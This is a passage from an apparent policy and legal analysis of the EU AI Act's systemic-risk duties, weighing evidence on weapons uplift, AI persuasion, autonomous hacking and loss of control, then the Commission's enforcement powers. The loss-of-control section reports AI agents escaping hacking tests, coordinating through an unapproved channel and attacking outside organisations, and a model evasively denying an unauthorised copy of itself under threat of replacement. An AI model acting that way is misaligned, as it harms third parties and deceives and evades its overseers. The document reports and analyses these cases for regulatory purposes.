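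The dilemma does not favour either side, and the Report makes no policy recommendations. A sceptic can point out that acting early can also do harm. For example, a model that refuses every question about hacking also refuses questions from people who defend hospital networks. The Report is also not independent of the Code, because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, helped to write the Code's Safety and Security chapter and sits on the scientific panel. However, more than 100 experts contributed to the Report, including nominees from over 30 countries, and AI companies reviewed it.

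Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some risks, including cybersecurity, but say that researchers still rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for others. The charge that the Code's four risks are speculative therefore needs a separate answer for each.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who call a risk speculative may mean any of the following:

- **Nobody has observed it.** A new bridge has never collapsed, but engineers know how it could and can estimate the chance.
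- **Nobody knows how it would happen.** Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, so an effect can be well documented while its mechanism is unknown.
- **Nobody can estimate its probability.** Geologists have recorded many earthquakes and understand their causes, but they cannot say how likely one is next Tuesday in a particular town with any precision.

A risk can be speculative in one of these senses but not in the others. The EU courts' bar on conjecture is closest to the second sense.

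### Biological and other weapons

By mid-2025, good evidence showed that models could answer difficult questions about biology. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with its own questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with a doctorate in biology score 40% to 50% on average. A model first scored higher than them in 2024, and later models have scored far higher. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

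Laboratory work takes practice, equipment and materials as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners do this work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

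Between June and August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but the estimate is very uncertain because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval ranges from participants with AI succeeding about a quarter as often as those without it to succeeding 2.6 times as often. At the upper end, AI would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

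Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results therefore make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

The other results lean slightly towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because that range includes 1, AI might have made no difference to the chance of success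 or even reduced it.

Some of the reasons for the weak effect may not last. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always spot these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Newer models make fewer of some kinds of mistakes, and people are getting used to working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

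The trial differs from a real attempt in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so a real novice would face more obstacles. The trial also included no trained biologists, who would face fewer obstacles.

Other studies have mixed results. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier comparisons of people with and without AI found little or no effect, mostly below statistical significance. A more recent Anthropic study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 are weaker evidence of danger than they look, because the companies took them after failing to rule out a danger, not after finding one.

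More research may not settle the matter quickly, at least in public. Bengio and colleagues note that realistically testing whether a model can help with a weapon could break national security law or an international treaty, and that publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, and governments classify much of the remaining data. The shortage of public evidence is a weaker guide to the size of this risk than it would be for an ordinary product.

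No publicly documented biological attack has depended on a general-purpose model. How a model could contribute to one is known in outline, because specialists know how to make such weapons and models can explain parts of the process. How much difference a model makes remains speculative, and nobody can put a probability on an attack. The Code puts radiological and nuclear weapons in the same category, but the Report has a section on biological and chemical risks and none on radiological or nuclear ones, so the public case for including them is thinner.

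### Harmful manipulation

Researchers can study persuasion much more freely than weapons, since they can ask volunteers to talk to a chatbot and measure how their views change. Before the drafters settled their list, a 2024 study of 2,190 participants had shown that short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The Report classes this effect as arguably beneficial, but the study shows that a model can shift deeply held beliefs. In two other experiments that Bengio and colleagues list, static AI-written political texts were about as persuasive as human-written ones.

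The newest experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared six leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a model or a person.

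The human side included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters were still less persuasive than the models after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the models write as briefly and as slowly as people.

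This last result suggests that the models persuade by making many checkable claims. They made about 37 in a normal conversation and 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims correlated closely with the effect on opinions. Participants could hardly tell false claims from true ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with a change of mind. A campaign run without regard for the truth could exploit this.

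Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or a professional fundraiser. The model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers by just under 7 pence.

None of this is harm to society, however, and giving to a children's charity is not harmful. The risk named in the Code is the distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and a successful experiment is several steps short of that.

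The effect fades. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

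The number of people who talk to a chatbot matters at least as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and 200,000 of them (2%) have one such conversation with a campaign's chatbot. If they responded like the people in the study, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.26 points on the 100-point scale at first, and by 0.04 points some months later. If half the electorate took part, the figures would be about 6.5 and 1. The study paid its participants to talk to the chatbot, so it doesn't show how many voters would choose to. Rival campaigns would also have their own chatbots.

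Evidence from outside the laboratory is even weaker. Bengio and colleagues found documented attempts to influence people with AI but little evidence that these attempts were widespread or especially effective. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own services found little evidence that people had widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations, which is closer to what the researchers tested.

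The argument about reach does not apply to important decision-makers, because an official who relies on a chatbot for advice is one person and may talk to it every day. But the experiments did not involve ministers or judges making real decisions. Models' ability to manipulate people is well measured, but harm at the scale the Code describes is still largely inferred.

Telling people they are talking to a machine may not help much. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Soares that AI is persuasive even when users know they are talking to it. Bengio and colleagues report that labels have not proved effective against manipulation.

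### Cyber offence

By mid-2025, criminals and groups linked to governments were already using models to write malicious code, study known software flaws and prepare fraudulent messages. Security companies and AI developers had both reported such use. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence for it strong. They are less sure that AI had increased the number or severity of attacks, because better detection could also explain a rise in the figures.

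At that time, models were mostly assistants. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, three months before the Code appeared. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

Each of these tasks tests a separate skill, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment.

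A model soon took over the second network too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, these scores are rough. A model that succeeds 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. But even one complete takeover shows that the models can do it.

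AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute warns that only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed few experts on those. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the length is increasing.

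The more serious limitation is that the simulated networks had no active security team defending them. The models also started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, poorly protected company networks once it has access, but that the tests do not show whether it could successfully attack a well-defended one. A power company or a large bank should be harder to attack than the simulation, although many hospitals and small firms may not be.

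Real attacks have moved in the same direction. In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops shortly afterwards, knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely on its own. Eight months later, Soares reported an unexpected cyber operation by an autonomous AI agent, which she described as the first known case.

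### Loss of control

That operation was the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that agents running on its models had probably been responsible. The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities and broke out of the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company.

A brief independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, and METR found less evidence that they wanted to steal the answers.

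A second incident took place at AISI, the institute that tests models for the British government. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

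A year earlier there was nothing comparable, and the evidence for loss of control consisted mainly of laboratory demonstrations, some of them rather artificial. In one from 2024, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages suggesting that it was about to be replaced. When a supposed manager asked about an unauthorised copy of the model, it gave evasive answers. This shows that a model can deceive its operators, but the instruction to defend its goal accounts for much of the behaviour. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had also found that models more often recognised when they were being tested, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

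Experts quoted by Soares thought the Hugging Face attack illustrated both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. Another reading is that the July incidents were failures of containment. On that view, engineers gave agents hacking tasks, left a route to the internet open, and monitored the agents too little. The agents were still pursuing something close to their assigned task, and people could stop them once they noticed. The remedy would be better isolation and monitoring.

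Which description is right depends partly on the definition of "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The July incidents do not meet that standard, because OpenAI and AISI regained control. The Report's statement that current systems lack the abilities for such a scenario predates the incidents, but the incidents do not refute it.

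The Code's description is broader, since it covers people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI was not reliably directing agents that spent three days attacking another company, and it took a week from the end of the attack to trace it to them. A reader who gives weight to the word "reliably" could call this a small, temporary loss of control. But the Code's description must be read with the Act's requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, which a single break-in at an American company may not meet.

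The two explanations are also compatible, because the open route to the internet would have been harmless if the agents had never done anything nobody asked for. METR's finding about the scoring fits both explanations. It gives no sign of a model seeking power, but it suggests that agents can harm outsiders as a by-product of pursuing an ordinary goal. That kind of harm is no longer only theoretical. No one has observed a model permanently escaping human control, and researchers have demonstrated only some of the abilities it would need. Any estimate of how likely such an escape is would be largely opinion.

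### Where the charge fails and where it holds

The table ranks the four risks by the strength of the public evidence. The order of the last two is debatable. Loss of control comes third because there have been real incidents, although the route to a biological attack is better understood.

| Risk | Real cases by mid-2025 | Real cases by late 2026 | Is the mechanism known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Attackers used models as assistants | A largely automated intrusion; an autonomous attack on a real company | Yes, shown from start to finish on undefended networks |
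| Harmful manipulation | Influence campaigns with little visible reach | Reported use of two-way AI conversations | Yes for changing individual opinions; uncertain for whole societies |
| Loss of control | None; laboratory demonstrations only | Unauthorised attacks during tests, later contained | Partly |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | None documented publicly | None documented publicly | Yes in outline; the model's contribution is uncertain |

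Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of large-scale harm from any of the four risks. In that sense, all four are speculative, including cyber offence. But if that were a reason not to act, it would also rule out action on many risks that governments already regulate.

For cyber offence, the second premise of the charge was already wrong in July 2025, because attackers were using models. There was less evidence then for the large, sophisticated attacks that the Code describes, and most of today's evidence for them appeared later.

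The second premise is half right about manipulation. The drafters had good experimental evidence that models could change people's minds, but little evidence that this was damaging society, and that is still largely the case in late 2026. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the sceptic some new support, since most of the persuasive effect had disappeared within months.

For weapons and loss of control, the answer depends on what "evidence" means in the first premise. If it means harm that has already happened, the second premise was true of both risks in July 2025, but the first is hard to defend because it would rule out any safeguard against an irreversible disaster until one had happened. If "evidence" means a serious scientific reason for concern, the first premise is reasonable, but the second was false for biological weapons, because models had already outperformed specialists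 on relevant tests. The second premise was closest to the truth for loss of control, which was the most speculative of the four risks when the drafters chose it. The evidence for that risk has also changed the most since then.

Even if the four risks were speculative in July 2025, it would not follow that the duties regulate speculation now, because signatories have to assess each new model with current evidence, including results from their own tests. It would be unfair to defend the drafters by citing incidents they could not have known about, but a 2026 assessment should be judged on more than what researchers knew in 2025.

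The sceptic can still argue that null results should count too. If a larger trial showed that current models gave novices no useful help in the laboratory, signatories would still have to assess the risk, because it is on the fixed list. But under the Code, scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk, and a provider could reasonably cite such a trial as a reason to do less. Hong and colleagues' trial is too small, and its models too old, to support that argument.

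## How much evidence does the Commission need to investigate, restrict or fine?

The Commission does not have to accept a provider's conclusion that its model's risks are acceptable. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test the model, request changes, take the model off the market and fine the provider. The table gives the condition for using each power, as set out in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

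| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is "necessary" for assessing compliance |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The information gathered so far is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
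| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke a rule or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can use any of these powers before harm has occurred. The Act's wording is more demanding for mitigation than for a recall, even though a recall is the more severe measure.

### Questions and tests

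The Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. It may ask for the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess that model's risks, so the Commission can ask any of them how it did so. Under Article 91, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose in the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

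Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a provider. According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system does not have to answer, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. But for models, Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

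Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model classified as posing them, and for this the article sets no minimum level of suspicion. Such an investigation typically follows a qualified alert from the scientific panel, but the Office can start without one. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, and it must give reasons when it asks for access to the model.

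The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules for this access. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (parameters learned in training), the servers it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about persuasion would hardly justify a copy of the weights.

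According to Mondaq, the Office can interview staff and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no such powers for models. For models, it depends on documents, tests, incident reports and outside tips. Businesses that build on a model can lodge complaints, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

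### Changing a model or taking it off the market

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Articles 53 and 54 cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. These requests are effectively binding, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

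The first of these powers doesn't cover Article 55. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore can't use it to make a provider assess its model's systemic risks, even if the provider has never done so. The Commission would have to fine the provider, restrict the model or carry out its own evaluation. The drafters may have thought the power to request mitigation covered Article 55 well enough, but Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks.

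The Commission can request mitigation measures only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The concern is about a risk, so officials need not show that harm is likely or has happened. "Substantiated" presumably means that they must have evidence the provider can examine and dispute. This standard is higher than the "reason to suspect" that allows the scientific panel to send an alert, but probably lower than proof that the risk exists.

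The concern must also come from an evaluation under Article 92. For the invented model that took over a simulated electricity network in about a fifth of attempts, results from two outside teams would justify questions and an evaluation straight away. The Office would have to do its own evaluation before requesting mitigation, though it could presumably use the teams' results as part of that.

The Act sets no specific evidential threshold for a recall. The Commission only has to find it "necessary and appropriate", without a prior evaluation or a substantiated concern. A provider facing a recall would argue that the legislators cannot have meant to make the harshest measure the easiest to justify. The word "necessary" partly answers this objection. A recall is not necessary if a milder measure, such as a better filter, would deal with the danger, so the Commission needs evidence that such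 measures would fail. In most cases, justifying a recall will therefore take more work than justifying a mitigation request. The missing threshold matters most in an emergency, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals using a model that the Office has not yet tested. No court has ruled on how much evidence the Commission would need then.

The implementing regulation allows the European Commission to take interim measures, including a temporary ban on making the model available. The Commission must first make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission has set itself a stricter express test for a temporary ban than the Act sets for a permanent one.

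Providers may dispute whether this power is valid. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and one on proceedings that may end in a fine. An implementing act can add detail to a law but cannot create a substantial new power, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that the ban only brings forward a restriction that Article 93 already allows.

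Many of these questions may never reach a formal decision. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If the provider then offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter without having to show that its concern was serious and substantiated.

### Fines punish a breach of duty

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could therefore pay up to EUR 600 million, while one with a turnover of EUR 100 million could pay up to EUR 15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

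There are four grounds for a fine:

- breaking a relevant provision of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

To be fined, a provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. None of the four grounds for a fine requires harm, but harm can affect the amount, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take account of commitments made under a code of practice. Having signed a code may reduce the fine for a provider that tried to keep its commitments, but may increase it for one that ignored them.

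### Two invented providers

Suppose a careful provider spends six weeks testing its model for cyber offence, hires outside evaluators and builds a filter against attack requests. It estimates the chance of a major attack on hospitals at 1% a year, which it considers acceptable with the filter in place. Within a year, criminals get round the filter with a trick that nobody had described before, and 40 hospitals lose access to their records.

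A careless provider releases a comparable model without assessing systemic risks at all. A year later nothing has happened.

The careful provider should not be fined for its assessment. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it did both. If "mitigate" meant "prevent every harm", even the best assessment would be no defence, and the requirement of intent or negligence would lose much of its purpose. The Commission has to judge negligence by what the provider could have known at release.

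The attack is still evidence about the assessment. Suppose an official had been 95% confident in the estimate of 1%, and thought there was a 5% chance that the true figure was 20%. The attack was twenty times as likely if the higher figure was right, so by Bayes' rule the higher figure is now slightly more probable than the lower one (51% against 49%). That is a strong reason to reopen the file and test the model. But the attack shows only that the estimate may have been wrong, which can happen even when an assessment is careful.

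Article 93 does not depend on fault, so the Commission can also request new safeguards or a withdrawal from a provider that has done nothing wrong, if the evaluation supports it. The provider must also report the attack without undue delay. If it waits two months, hoping that nobody will notice, the Commission can fine it for the delay.

The careless provider broke Article 55 when it released the model, even if no harm follows. The breach is easy to prove because the provider has no documentation to give the Commission when asked. With a turnover of EUR 2 billion, it faces a fine of up to EUR 60 million, though the lack of harm may reduce the amount. If it hurriedly writes an assessment and presents it as an old one, it commits a further breach by supplying misleading information. If an evaluation found the model harmless, the Commission would have no ground for requesting mitigation but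 could still impose the fine.

If the Commission could fine a company only after harm occurred, skipping a proper assessment could be cheaper than doing one. Suppose the assessment cost EUR 2 million, the chance of harm was 1% a year, and the maximum fine was EUR 60 million. The expected fine would be at most EUR 600,000 a year, so the company would save money over a year or two by skipping the assessment. If the Commission can fine the omission itself, even a 10% chance of detection raises the maximum expected fine to EUR 6 million.

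Most disputes will fall between these two cases. A provider might run 100 hacking tasks over three days, with two employees and no outside evaluators, and present this as its assessment. The Commission would have to show that this fell short of the state of the art and that the provider knew or should have known. It would need experts to show this, and the provider would bring its own. A signatory would find it harder to defend the three days, because the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

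### The provider's defences

Article 94 of the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya) gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. In urgent cases the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards.

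Providers have more detailed rights before a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it may extend that deadline if the provider gives good reasons. The Commission limits the reply to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. Fifty pages are enough for most legal arguments, but a dispute about whether a test revealed everything a model can do may need hundreds, most of which would have to qualify as annexes.

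After receiving the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance may read nearly all of the file unredacted. Neither they nor the provider can see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. This could hurt a provider that wants to show that the panel's experts disagreed with one another.

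When the Commission appoints an independent expert to test a model, it must look at the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the model's provider may submit reasons to doubt the expert's independence. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as experts without a call for applicants.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends, so if the careless provider withdrew its unassessed model in 2029, the Commission would have until 2034. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings can extend that limit.

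A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court can only annul a recall, mitigation request or designation, and it will probably defer to the Commission on technical questions. A provider can therefore get a fuller review of a EUR 20 million fine than of a recall that costs it EUR 500 million in sales.

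### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office used its powers for the first time in August, when it sent formal requests to companies. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. That fits *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which quoted a Commission spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests. Mondaq's date of 29 August therefore cannot be right. The Commission appears not to have published a date.

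Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, and covered how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor use after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties.

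The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Executive Vice-President Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission did not write to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. A request in August was therefore more a sign that the Office lacked information about a company than that it suspected a dangerous model.

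### The autumn requests and the testing exemption

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October were about incidents in which agents running on the two companies' models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew. On 31 July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

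The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches of containment and the companies' response to them. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October. The Commission probably sent the requests between 9 October, when the scientific panel held a special meeting, and 12 October, when Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers.

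Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the Act, believe that the testing phase is a gap in the law (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

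The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the text if the model has never been placed on the market. Breaking out of a test does not place a model on the market, and nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exemption because a test went badly. The Commission's position is much stronger for a model already on the market, because the exemption covers only testing before that point. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. If customers in the EU could already use Sol, OpenAI had to assess its risks regardless of what happened to the unreleased model.

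The Commission does not need to settle whether the Act applies before it asks questions, because it needs the answers to learn which models were involved and whether they were on the market. A provider that refuses to reply because it thinks the Act does not apply risks having a court disagree.

There is no public sign that by early December 2026 the Commission had opened formal proceedings against a provider, requested mitigation, ordered a recall or imposed a fine under these rules.

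### Staff and outside evaluators

Reports of the AI Office's size differ. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, while The New Indian Express put the number at around 125 in October. Virkkunen said it had 140, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan said the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

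By any of these counts, the Office is small for the task. Pour Demain, a policy group whose findings appear in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The staff shortage affects how much evidence the Commission can gather more than how much it needs. A few people can send a request in a few days. To require mitigation, the Commission needs a full evaluation to establish a "serious and substantiated concern", and to impose a fine for an inadequate assessment, it must argue with a company that has far more specialists.

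The Commission can also have trouble getting access to a model. The New Indian Express reported that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a provider for withholding access, but a fine does not lift a US export control order.

Outside evaluators could make up for some of the shortage. On 27 November, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its internal models, staff and documents much like an employee's. They could see models before release and watch how the company makes decisions, which they could not learn from testing the finished model. Workshop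 participants will discuss who should qualify as an evaluator, how long evaluators should stay and what they may publish if the provider objects. The Office has not yet decided to require such evaluations.

### Early enforcement or restraint?

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate its small enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The signatories argued that the whole regime would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties where they were appropriate. Companies also have little reason to pay for thorough assessments if they face no consequences for superficial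 ones.

The Commission's own approach is more cautious. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. There is a reasonable case for this. Engineers explain their doubts more freely when they do not expect a fine, and the Office needs to hear those doubts because the companies know more about their models than it does. Methods for testing models are also still changing. If the Commission fined a company for falling short of a standard that experts dispute and then lost in court, later cases would be harder.

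Political pressure also gives the Commission a reason for restraint, though one unrelated to the strength of the evidence. After the EU announced a EUR 890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price".

The experience with OpenAI and Anthropic partly supports both sides. Informal contact gave the Commission early warning of the incidents, but the documents that followed were inadequate, and it had to make a formal request. The arguments for restraint are strongest against early fines for assessments whose quality experts dispute. They are weak against requests and evaluations, which are not penalties and help the Office learn, and against fining a provider like the careless one, which has no assessment to dispute.

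## Do the duties amount to precaution?

The rules for general-purpose models are precautionary only if they require protection while the risk is still in doubt. The Commission's power to fine a provider whose model has never harmed anyone does not by itself make them precautionary, because ordinary preventive rules also allow penalties before harm occurs. Police fine drivers for speeding on empty roads, for example, and speed limits are preventive because speeding is known to be dangerous.

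The five-part test produces different results for the duties in Article 55, the Commission's power to designate models, and the Code. The Code comes closest to precaution in the EU sense. Article 55 clearly requires providers to investigate unproven risks, but it is less clear whether they must withhold a model because of such a risk. Designation makes a model subject to those duties but does not itself restrict the model.

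### The Act does not name the principle

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) write in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that the EU has not formally invoked the precautionary principle in its digital policy of the past decade, in which they include the AI Act.

The omission may be deliberate, since the legislators' 2023 product safety regulation requires those who apply it to take account of precaution. But leaving the principle out of the Act does not rule it out. The treaty mentions it only for the environment, yet the Court of Justice applied precautionary reasoning to British beef. The Act also aims at "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission's 2000 guidance allows officials to take precautions when a suspected danger could be inconsistent with the high level of protection the EU has chosen.

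The main practical effect of the Act's silence on the precautionary principle is that the Commission would have to persuade a court that the principle applies to AI models before relying on it, whereas an authority that enforces product safety law can cite it directly. Recital (g) of the Code names the principle, but independent experts wrote that text a year after the Act, so it is poor evidence of what the legislators meant.

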